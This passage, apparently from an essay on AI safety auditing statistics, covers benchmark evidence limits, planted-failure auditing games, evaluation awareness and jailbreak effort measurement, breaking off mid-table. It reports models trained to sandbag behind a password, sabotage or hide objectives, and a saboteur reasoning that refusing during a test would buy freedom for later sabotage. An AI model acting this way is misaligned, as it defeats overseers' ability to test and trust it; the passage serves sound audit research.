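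Suppose the auditor tests the experts on an assistant known to be unsafe. Half of them find the weakness and exploit it repeatedly, each succeeding with 20 of 100 prompts, and the rest never find it, so 10% of all prompts succeed. An auditor who treats prompts as independent trials would calculate that a clean campaign of 100 prompts against an unsafe assistant has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰. After a clean campaign, that auditor would cut the odds that an assistant is unsafe about 38,000-fold. But half of all campaigns against an unsafe assistant are clean, so the odds should only halve.

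To get a second trial, the auditor has to restart the search with a different expert, or with a different random seed if a program does the searching, and pass on nothing from the first attempt. Experts who share notes may well find more failures, but the auditor can no longer count their searches as separate trials.

### The most that a benchmark can show

Kaur's July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company research group, is mainly about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. It defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which any one result obtainable within a feasible budget could shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk. Each test has one ceiling for results that point towards safety and another for results that point towards danger. For a benchmark, the strongest result in favour of safety is no failures.

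Kaur calculates the ceiling by comparing a failure rate with a rate half as high, because a 50% reduction is the most commonly claimed improvement in safety reports. The table shows how the odds of the higher rate change for a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench.

| Higher rate (the alternative is half of it) | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Fall 14-fold | Fall 6.8-fold |
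| 1 in 200 | Fall 3.7-fold | Fall 1.8-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 | Fall 1.3-fold | Rise 1.5-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | Fall 1.03-fold | Rise 1.9-fold |

When failures are rare, a clean benchmark is nearly worthless and one failure says more. When they are common, the clean result says more. The two carry equal weight at a "crossing rate" of about

ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)],

where *n* is the number of prompts and *r* is the lower rate divided by the higher one. For 520 prompts and *r* = 0.5, this is about one in 750. With 100,000 prompts it is about one in 144,000.

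Kaur presents this as a defence of benchmarks, since at a rate of 1% a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed failure. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because at 1% the auditor would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one also suggests a lower rate. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, and the clean one favours it more. The rate must be between about one in 750 and one in 375 for a clean result to outweigh a failure that points the other way.

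These comparisons concern how often a system fails. A reproduced failure is much stronger evidence about whether the system can fail at all. If the chance of wrongly confirming a failure is 1%, a confirmed failure raises the odds that the system can fail 100-fold.

Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the feasible maximum for a benchmark and calculates that finding no failures could at least halve the odds only for failure rates of about 1.4 in 100,000 or higher. Below that rate, Kaur argues, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The limit depends on the assumed maximum, though, and OpenAI's replay study used about 1.3 million conversations.

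Halving the odds that a model is unsafe may not be enough either. Kaur bases the required reduction on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start out even, a search that finds no failures has to cut them 100-fold. That takes 915 prompts at a failure rate of one in 100 and 92,097 at one in 10,000.

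Kaur then applies these calculations to eight published test suites. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and a new model fails half as often, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% with XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59% with SafetyBench, which has 2,100. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. Ruling out a 1% failure rate in a single model takes fewer prompts, and seven of the eight suites have enough. None has enough to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. A model that fails that often would get through AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

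Kaur assumes the failure rates, so the audit compares only the sizes of the suites. Two of the eight suites don't test for harmful answers in the usual sense. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that a model should not refuse, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. These details don't affect the main finding that the suites are far too small to test for rare failures. The detection rates in Kaur's examples of expert campaigns are also hypothetical, so an auditor has to measure the real ones.

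### Measuring detection power with planted failures

Software engineers have long used error seeding to measure how good testers are. Someone secretly adds known bugs to a program and counts how many the testers find. If they find 15 of 20 planted bugs, their detection power is about 75%. If they also find 30 real bugs, the program probably had about 40 originally, so about ten remain. This estimate assumes that the real bugs are as easy to find as the planted ones.

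An AI auditor can do the same with a positive control, a system known to contain the failure. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests find the failure.

Suppose the company secretly weakens a copy of the support assistant, and five of ten campaigns find the weakness. The estimated detection power is 50%, but with so few campaigns it could plausibly be as low as 22%. If four campaigns against the real assistant then found nothing, the odds that it has such a weakness would fall by a factor of 16 at 50% power, but only 2.7 at 22%. The auditor also needs copies without the weakness, to see how often the experts report failures that aren't there.

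Researchers have tried this on language models in "auditing games", in which one group trains a model to misbehave and a second group, which isn't told what the misbehavior is, tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which the model had learned to seek high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to hide this objective. Three of the four human teams identified it.

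People can play such an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports on AI agents that played it many times. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents succeeded in 42%. Another agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to confirm them.

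Two other games also included harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the planted failure was sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during tests. The researchers trained two models to do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Three other models were harmless, but the researchers gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage. A colleague then had two hours to pick them out from two harmless models, using transcripts from an automated agent.

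| Game | Planted failures caught | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, human teams | 3 of 4 teams succeeded | No harmless models |
| Sandbagging, first phase (160 hours of work) | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, second phase (80 more hours, with the ability to retrain the models) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Open sabotage, human with automated agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The first phase of the sandbagging game shows why *q*₀ matters. The testers flagged every harmless model and cleared only one model, a sandbagger. They wrote that they were confident it was the only one fit for release. If those proportions held in general, a clean verdict from this team would be evidence that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of testers are too few to estimate detection rates.

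The perfect score for open sabotage also comes from only three cases, so it is compatible with a detection power as low as 37%. The human was essential, since the automated agent's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they were lost in averages over about 2,100 transcripts, many of which showed other misbehaviour. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would catch a current Claude model that was openly sabotaging the company. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't tell us much about a model that hides what it does.

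In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of one model, covering 14 planted behaviours such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each of several sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%.

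The detection rates behind these averages vary widely between behaviours. The agent with ordinary chat detected excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. It detected opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts on one version, but in 15 of 16 with the best tool. Repeating a search 16 times won't help much if the tool is wrong for that failure.

The success rates also don't measure false alarms. Every model had something to find, and the agent had to make ten guesses about each one and succeeded if any of them was right. An auditor who used the agent on a real system would get ten guesses even if nothing was wrong.

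### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

The way a failure is planted can affect the chance of finding it as much as the failure itself does. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing how the model behaves. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51% of attempts on the easiest combination and 22% on the hardest. No one knows which of these combinations is closer to a failure that arises by accident.

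Tests on planted failures could overstate or understate how well a search finds natural ones. Deliberately training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces inside it, which would make planted failures easier to find. Taylor and colleagues suggest that natural sandbagging might be easier to catch than the sandbagging in their models, because a model that decides to sandbag may write out its reasoning, while their models underperformed by habit. But they add that a model with a strategy could adapt to the tests.

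A sensible response is to plant several versions of a failure using different methods and rely on the lowest detection power rather than the average. A failure that occurred naturally is better, if the company has one. For example, if an old version of the support assistant once leaked data to real customers, the auditor can check whether new experts who haven't heard of the incident find that leak.

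The control must also run with the same settings as the real system. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. One of them can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning off, its answers to test questions got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. With reasoning on, they looked no worse than after training on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. A test that detects the damage in one setting can therefore miss it in another. Kaplan also compared two samples of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how large a difference appears by chance. Most studies of this kind leave out this useful check on false alarms.

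### If the model recognises the test

A model might behave well because it can tell that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activations of six models also differ between test prompts and prompts from real use.

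These studies measure whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act on it. Kaplan looked for signs that models do act on it and found none, since the questions that looked most like tests showed as much change as the others. But one of the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' game did consider that it might be in a test. When asked to release another AI model without permission, it wrote that if this was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later, and then it refused. The auditor could read this reasoning, but someone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

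If a model does change its behaviour when it recognises a test, detection power measured on a positive control is too high, because the model with the planted weakness may not have been hiding it. Suppose campaigns find the planted weakness half the time, but the real assistant recognises 80% of campaigns and behaves perfectly during those. The true detection power is then 10%, and four clean campaigns cut the odds of a weakness 1.5-fold instead of 16-fold. If the assistant recognises every campaign, even a thousand clean ones provide no evidence. Kaur makes a similar general point that when one strategy governs all of a model's behaviour under test, adding more tests can't get around it.

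A search may find nothing because the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well. To address this, the auditor can make the tests more realistic, or check whether the search still catches a positive control, a model deliberately given the failure, after training it to behave well whenever it recognises a test. A random sample of real conversations avoids the problem because no one was testing the model during them.

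### When passing an audit certifies robustness

Zhou and colleagues ask what conditions a search must meet before finding no failures can certify a system. They set up two opposed null hypotheses, which are claims that stand until the evidence is strong enough to reject them.

- **The model's null** is that the system has no failure mode. A failure mode here is a group of inputs that makes up at least a minimum share of use and on which the average score falls below a chosen threshold.
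- **The auditor's null** is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a stated budget and from then on keep choosing groups that fail.

Rejecting the model's null shows that the system has a failure mode, but rejecting the auditor's null shows only that the system has passed this auditor's test. Both nulls can be false if the system has a weakness that the auditor's strategy isn't good enough to find. The statistical method treats each test as a bet against one of the nulls, and it stays valid even if the auditor uses the results so far to pick cases and decide when to stop.

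Passing an audit certifies that the system has no failure mode only if the search strategy is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that if a failure mode exists, the strategy would eventually settle on groups that fail. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the two null hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, so rejecting the auditor's null amounts to confirming the model's. Random sampling can meet the condition if the auditor uses the results to learn, with increasing accuracy, where the system does badly, but a human expert who keeps trying familiar tricks is not guaranteed to meet it.

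Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that did worse on chemistry questions than on other science questions. Auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often missed the weakness and passed the system. Adaptive auditors, who shifted their sampling towards areas that looked weak, caught it more often. When the system had no weakness, the adaptive auditors needed many more cases before they could pass it. This is appropriate, because finding nothing is informative only if the search was thorough.

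The condition guarantees success only eventually, but an auditor looking for rare failures has to stop at some point. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring an auditor's strength to future work, so in practice the auditor still has to plant failures and count how many the search finds.

The minimum size of a failure mode, which was 5% of inputs in the experiments, is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the support assistant's bad prompt arrives once in ten million conversations and works 30% of the time. The prompt would add less than one in a million to the failure rate of any group that large, so the assistant could pass a perfect audit of this kind and still sometimes disclose data when someone typed the prompt. The auditor could lower the minimum to one in ten million, but would then have to sample ten million conversations at random, on average, to reach such a group once.

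## Stating robustness by the search effort it withstood

A clean search gives neither a failure rate nor proof that a system can't fail. It does show that some amount of effort, by some people, was not enough. The auditor can claim exactly that:

> Searchers of skill *S*, with access *A* and budget *B*, found no failure of class *F* in version *V*.

A claim that a system withstood a given amount of search describes what happened, so the evidence fully supports it. How well it predicts the next attacker's success depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed, and on how closely that attacker resembles the searchers.

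### The five parts of the claim

**Failure class.** Researchers who test safeguards often look for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on most harmful requests of a given kind. Davies reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, needed five hours to find one for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. The claim "The safeguards withstood an hour of expert attack" would therefore be true for biological misuse and false for other harmful content.

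The class also needs a threshold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of 72 test requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. But the AI judges missed about 24% of the real successes when checked against human labels. If the misses are spread evenly, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count, so testers could find one and still report no universal jailbreak.

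A model's name alone does not identify the version tested, because the instructions, filters and settings around the model also affect how hard it is to break. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final setup. The six hours may therefore apply to a different system from the one people use.

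**Skill.** Timm and colleagues collected 67 known attack techniques. A program made 1,000 random combinations of them, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one of five domains.

| Model | Out of 1,000 random combinations | Out of 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
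| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's combinations succeeded about 12 times as often as the program's on Grok and about 26 times as often on Gemini. Yet the expert's list produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which AISI broke in six hours. The two teams may have tested different configurations, but Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adapts an attack to the model's answers. Reporting only "no universal jailbreak found in GPT-5.5" would therefore mislead readers about the model's robustness.

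Davies reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. An attacker with a private copy can remove the filters and retrain the model. A robustness claim about the support assistant should specify whether the experts had access only to the chat window or could also read the assistant's instructions and plant text in documents that it reads. Otherwise, readers may assume that a clean result from the chat window covers the other routes.

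A robustness claim should include the search budget, because otherwise someone who looked for one minute can truthfully say they found nothing. It should also include how the searchers divided the budget, because four 10-hour campaigns can't find an attack that takes 20 hours to develop.

### Queries, hours, computation and money

Queries are the easiest unit to count. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that repeated queries are separate attempts only if something varies between them, either the attacker's prompt or the system's response. It recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts, which should give a figure close to 1. It also reports how many queries an attacker would need on average before the first success. If *k* of *M* recorded attempts succeeded, and the attempts had come in random order, this would be

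(*M* + 1) / (*k* + 1).

Four successes in 99 attempts give a figure of 20 queries. But a query that an expert spent an hour preparing counts the same as one a program generated in a millisecond.

Expert-hours include the time spent thinking, so they suit human searches better. But experts vary in skill, and an hour of the best expert's work may achieve as much as a week of another's.

Researchers can report the effort of an automated search as the amount of computation it took. Beyer and colleagues count the arithmetic operations that an attack performs, a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware. OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-5.6 that it used over 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. One such chip would need about 80 years, and at an assumed $1.50 an hour the search would cost about a million dollars.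 To know how much of this effort the safeguards withstood, we would also need to know what the search found and how soon.

Stating search effort in dollars allows human labor and computing to be added together. Timm and colleagues estimate that their random search costs about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports an estimated statistical lower bound of $14,000 on the cost of finding one by the same method. The cost would probably be higher for attackers without FAR.AI's tools, but it might be much lower for attackers with a better method.

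It seems best to report queries, hours and computation separately and to add a price as a summary. Readers need the original quantities to recalculate the price when wages or computing costs change.

### Safes and ciphers

Safe makers have used this kind of claim for decades. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, rates a safe TL-15 if experienced testers with common hand and power tools can't open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it in 15 minutes. Only time spent working on the safe counts. A TL-30 safe has to last 30 minutes against a wider range of tools. The rating therefore specifies all five parts of the claim.

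A buyer can compare the rating with how quickly help would arrive. If an alarm brings guards within ten minutes, 15 minutes of resistance is enough. Delay protects an AI system in the same way only if someone is watching, for example if the company notices the attack and closes the account. A burglar also has to cut open every safe separately, whereas an attacker can copy a working prompt with no extra effort, so the effort of finding the first jailbreak is not a measure of the effort each misuse takes.

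Cryptographers express a cipher's strength as a security level. A level of 128 bits means the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try all 2¹²⁸ keys, and each extra bit doubles the work.

Nobody has proved that a faster attack on such a cipher is impossible. Confidence in it comes from decades of public attempts to break a fixed design and, for some systems, from proofs that any successful attack would also solve a well-studied mathematical problem. Language models have no equivalent of a key bit that a developer can add to make an attack harder by a calculable amount. There is also no known proof that breaking a model's safeguards requires solving a hard problem, and a single sentence may be enough. Developers replace their models every few months, which leaves outsiders little time to study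 any one of them. For now, testers have to measure how long AI systems withstand attack, as they do with safes.

### How success grows with attempts

An effort curve shows how an attacker's success rate rises with the budget. The best-known early example comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tried up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests, and counted a request as a success for the attacker if any version drew a harmful answer. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old, the success rate was 0.6% with one unaltered query per request, 41% with 100 altered versions, and 78% with 10,000.

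With *N* for the number of attempts per request, the results roughly followed a power law,

−ln(success rate) = *aN*^(−*b*).

The figures for 100 and 10,000 attempts imply that *b* is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves the left-hand side. If the law continued to hold, 100,000 attempts would break about 88% of the requests. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the final success rate and were off by 4.6 percentage points on average across text, images and sound. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

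*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers the explanation that some requests are much harder to break than others, and the easy ones are broken first. The paper models the logarithm of a request's difficulty as a bell curve. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models tested, the fitted curve implies that a typical request takes about 80 attempts to break on average, while one that is two standard deviations harder takes about 2,750. When difficulties vary like this, the share of unbroken requests doesn't follow an exact power law. The exponent grows slowly with the number of attempts, so a power law fitted to a small number of attempts overestimates the system's robustness to a large number.

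Biroli fitted the model to small experiments and predicted the results of 10,000 attempts per request. The evidence comes from five open AI models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly from adding random noise to their internal representations of the prompt. The theory doesn't cover the attackers an auditor should worry about most, those who learn from each answer.

Such a curve also stops being informative once it reaches 100%. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks the highest elicitation probability among the prompts an attacker has found so far. This is estimated from the most probable continuations of each prompt, which requires access to the model's probabilities and leaves out unlikely answers. In tests of four small open models on 100 harmful requests, the measure before any attack was 0.21 for Mistral-7B and 0.004 for two Qwen models.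 After 18 standard attack prompts, all three had given at least one harmful answer to every request, but the measure was 0.78 for Mistral and about 0.91 for the Qwen models. Mistral thus went from looking like the weakest of the three to looking like the strongest.

### How success grows with skill

Both the attacker's ability and the number of attempts matter. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from 22 AI models and used them as attackers in more than 600 pairings with target models. Each attack made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. Averaged over the targets, the success rate rose almost linearly with the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For a single target, it followed an S-shaped curve and was sharply lower when the attacker scored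 below the target.

An auditor shouldn't assume that a more capable model needs a smaller search. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human red-teamers, whose ability is roughly fixed, will become less effective as models improve, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In data from a public contest between human attackers and AI models, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted. The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues' own data also include four early Llama models that resisted attacks much better than their test scores predicted.

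### Hours needed to break a system

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so it reports how long they took to find. In the report's main comparison, the expert time required differed about 40-fold between two systems released six months apart. Anthropic has published figures for searches in which many people take part and may find nothing. It offered outsiders rewards for finding jailbreaks that got past its classifiers, separate AI models that screen prompts and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a later version.

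| System and failure class | Effort | Universal jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system in AISI's comparison, biological misuse | 10 minutes of expert time | Yes, using a publicly known weakness |
| System released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours of expert time | Yes, a new one |
| GPT-5.5, malicious cyber requests | 6 hours | Yes |
| Anthropic's prototype classifiers, ten forbidden questions | Over 3,000 hours by 183 people (estimated) | No |
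| Anthropic's public demonstration, February 2025, eight questions | About 3,700 hours by 339 people (estimated) | Yes, one |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026, eight questions | Over 1,700 hours | No |

The table can't be read as a ranking, because AISI's hours come from a few specialists, whereas the public demonstration was open to anyone. The systems also differ in ways the hours don't measure. Anthropic's prototype refused so many harmless questions that it was impractical to deploy. The version in the public demonstration refused far fewer, so we can't tell whether it was broken because more people attacked it or because the system had changed.

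An auditor also cannot apply the rule of three to the 3,000 clean hours, because hours spent by the same person are not independent trials.

### The chance that the next test finds something new

An auditor deciding when to stop wants to know what more searching would find. Software testers estimate this with a method borrowed from ecology. They use it in fuzz testing, where one program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another to make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each type of bug as a species and each test as a day of collecting specimens. If many types of bug have turned up only once, there are probably more types to find.

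The usual estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

chance that the next test shows a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of tests).

If 6 failure types each appeared once in 200 independent tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is about 6/200, or 3%. Suppose we shuffle the 200 tests. Six of them showed a type that no other test did, so whichever test comes last has a 3% chance of showing a type not seen in the others. Because six is a small count, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. This estimate also doesn't measure how severe the next type would be.

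The argument requires that the order of the tests doesn't matter, but in an adaptive search it does, because each result influences the next test. Suppose the tester repeats each of the six failures once to confirm it and records the repeats in the same log. Every type has now appeared at least twice, so the estimate falls from 3% to zero, although the system hasn't changed and the tester has tried nothing new. The automated search by Zhang and colleagues has this problem throughout, because it is designed to return to the kinds of risk that have produced failures.

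Learning can also make new failures easier to find. Once an expert has seen how the support assistant formats a customer's record, they may quickly think of other ways to extract one. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) examines fuzzing programs that learn from earlier inputs. Standard estimates of residual risk were much too low for these programs, so a tester who relied on them might have to continue testing for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

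The auditor can still use the estimate if each independent campaign counts as one test. One of the four campaigns against the support assistant found a type of failure that the others missed, so the estimated chance that a fifth campaign would find a new type is 25%. But with only four campaigns, the true chance could be below 1% or as high as 80%.

### Why these claims go out of date

A statement about a past search stays true, but it becomes less useful as attackers improve. They improve fastest by learning from each other. Once a method is public, other attackers can use it without spending the hours it took to discover. AISI's experts needed only ten minutes to break the weaker system because someone had already published the weakness.

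Better methods also reduce the effort an attack needs. Beyer and colleagues matched the success rates of existing attacks with up to 100 times less computation by sampling more answers. Hughes and colleagues combined their attack with another known technique and needed 274 attempts instead of 6,000 to succeed on 74% of the requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If someone made FAR.AI's search a hundred times more efficient, a lower bound of $14,000 would become $140. Attackers can also use each new AI model as it comes out, while the system under attack may stay the same.

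In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

Ciphers also become easier to break over time, but part of that change is predictable. In 1998, a machine that cost less than $250,000 broke the 56-bit cipher DES in under three days. This surprised few cryptographers, because they knew how many keys the machine had to try and how fast computers were improving. But nobody can calculate when someone will discover a new way to jailbreak a model, so a robustness claim needs a date, a statement of whether the searchers could use published methods, and conditions under which it lapses.

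### A claim for the support assistant

The auditor can't report that the searches found no disclosures, because one of the four campaigns did. But suppose the experts also tried to obtain other customers' payment details and all four failed. Suppose too that the auditor tested the method on a copy with a planted weakness of that kind. With invented details for the rest, the auditor could write:

> From 1 to 12 September 2026, four professional red-teamers, each with at least three years' experience of attacking AI chat systems, tested release 4.2 of the support assistant with its live instructions, filters and access controls. Each worked separately for ten hours through ordinary customer accounts, and could use any published method, use any commercial AI model and spend up to $500 on computing. A prompt counted as a failure if it made the assistant disclose another customer's data, as confirmed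 against the company's records, in at least one in ten fresh conversations. One red-teamer found such a prompt after six hours, and it worked in 30 of 100 fresh conversations. None of the four obtained payment details. Five of ten similar campaigns against a copy of the assistant found a planted weakness that exposed payment details. These results do not measure how often the assistant discloses data in ordinary use. They expire on 12 March 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model, its instructions, its filters or its access to data, or if anyone publishes a method that breaks a similar system in less than ten hours.

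## What repairing the failures found does to the evidence

After the expert finds a prompt that makes the support assistant disclose data, the company will want to repair the assistant so that the prompt no longer works. Most searches are meant to find failures so that developers can remove them. But the repaired assistant is a different system from the one the auditor tested, so the auditor has to work out what the repair achieved and which of the old results still apply.

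Software engineers have argued since the 1980s about the related question of whether a team with a limited budget should hunt for failures or run the program on a random sample of expected uses and fix whatever goes wrong.

### Dividing up the inputs or drawing them at random

In partition testing, the tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and tries one or a few from each. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared this with picking inputs at random, simulating both methods on programs with 25 or 50 groups of inputs and one test per group. Each group had a 2% chance of failing on almost all its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5%. Random testing was nearly as likely to find a failure, although these conditions should have favoured partition testing. On average, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests.

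Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this so counterintuitive that they repeated the simulation with many other settings. They report that random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. But the simulated programs failed on about 4% of uses, far more than a released program should, so Hamlet and Taylor also modelled rarer failures. In one model, ordinary use seldom reached 24 of the 25 groups. Partition testing was clearly better when each of those 24 had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, but random testing was better when that chance was only 0.1%.

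Hamlet and Taylor argue that dividing up the inputs helps only if it puts extra tests where failures are likely. They therefore recommend "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that has failed before, that the least experienced programmer wrote, or that makes a designer uneasy. Red teams choose their targets in much the same way. Hamlet and Taylor also warn that passing one test in each of 100 groups supports only a claim that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses, however cleverly the tester chose the groups.

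### The failure rate that remains after repair

Those comparisons counted a method as successful if it found at least one failure. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) instead compares the failure rates that remain after the team has repaired every failure it found. The paper calls searching for failures "debug testing" and sampling expected use "operational testing".

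Programmers often disagree about which part of a program is at fault, so Frankl and colleagues define a "failure region" as the set of failing inputs that a particular repair fixes. For simplicity, call this a fault. Suppose a program has one fault, which an ordinary use triggers with probability *q* and a search test triggers with probability *d*. After *T* tests, and a repair if any test triggered the fault, the expected failure rate is

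*q*(1 − *d*)^*T* for debug testing and *q*(1 − *q*)^*T* for operational testing.

Debug testing therefore wins if *d* is larger than *q*. If search tests cost more, the same budget pays for fewer of them. For small probabilities, debug testing then wins if

*d* × (number of search tests) > *q* × (number of random tests).

In ten hours, someone could read 600 of the support assistant's conversations at a minute each. If the expert's prompt arrives once in ten million conversations and works 30% of the time, the reader has about one chance in 55,000 of seeing it cause a disclosure. One of the four ten-hour search campaigns found the prompt, so searching was almost certainly the better way to find this fault. But if one conversation in 100 triggered a fault, the reader would find it 99.8% of the time, and few experts could do better by searching.

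With several faults, the expected failure rate after debug testing is

Σ *qᵢ*(1 − *dᵢ*)^*T*, summed over the faults.

Debug testing is still better if it is more likely than ordinary use to trigger each fault. Otherwise, which method is better depends on which faults debug testing finds and how many tests the team can run. In an example from Frankl and colleagues, ordinary use triggers one fault once in 1,000 uses and each of 19 others once in 10,000. The debug tester spreads the tests evenly over 20 groups of inputs, each containing one fault. A test in the common fault's group has a 5% chance of triggering it, but a test in any other group has only a one-in-100,000 chance of triggering that group's fault.

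| Number of tests | Failures per 10,000 uses after debug testing | Failures per 10,000 uses after operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 400 | 22.6 | 25.0 |
| 1,318 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 7 |

The debug tester is ahead at first because they find the common fault sooner. Once that fault is repaired, they make almost no progress, while the operational tester keeps finding the other faults. In practice, the team wouldn't know when to switch methods, because the right time depends on faults it hasn't found.

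A tester can also be good at finding faults but unlikely to reach a required failure rate. In another of the paper's examples, a program has one fault that causes a failure in 1% of uses and five that each cause one in 0.1%. With six tests, a debug tester who has a 50% chance of finding each small fault has a 97% chance of finding at least one fault, compared with 9% for an operational tester. But the debug tester has only a 4.1% chance of reducing the total failure rate to 1%, compared with 5.8% for the operational tester. To reach that target, the team must remove the large fault or all five small ones, and the debug tester runs only one test on the part of the program with the large fault.

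### Counting the faults removed

Suppose a system has one fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 uses and 100 other faults that each cause a failure once in 10 million uses. The table shows what different repairs would achieve at a million uses a day.

| Repair | Faults removed | Failures per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,010 |
| 90 of the rare faults | 90 | 1,001 |
| The common fault | 1 | 10 |

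Removing 90 rare faults cuts the failure rate by less than 1%, while removing the one fault that causes most failures cuts it about 100-fold. A team that kept finding rare faults would repair many of them and barely lower the failure rate. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

Real software can be almost as lopsided. In 1984, Edward Adams published data on faults in nine of IBM's most widely used software products. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his figures, which are averaged here over the nine products.

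| How often a typical user would meet a given fault | Share of all fixes | Share of the failures a typical user would see |
|---|---|---|
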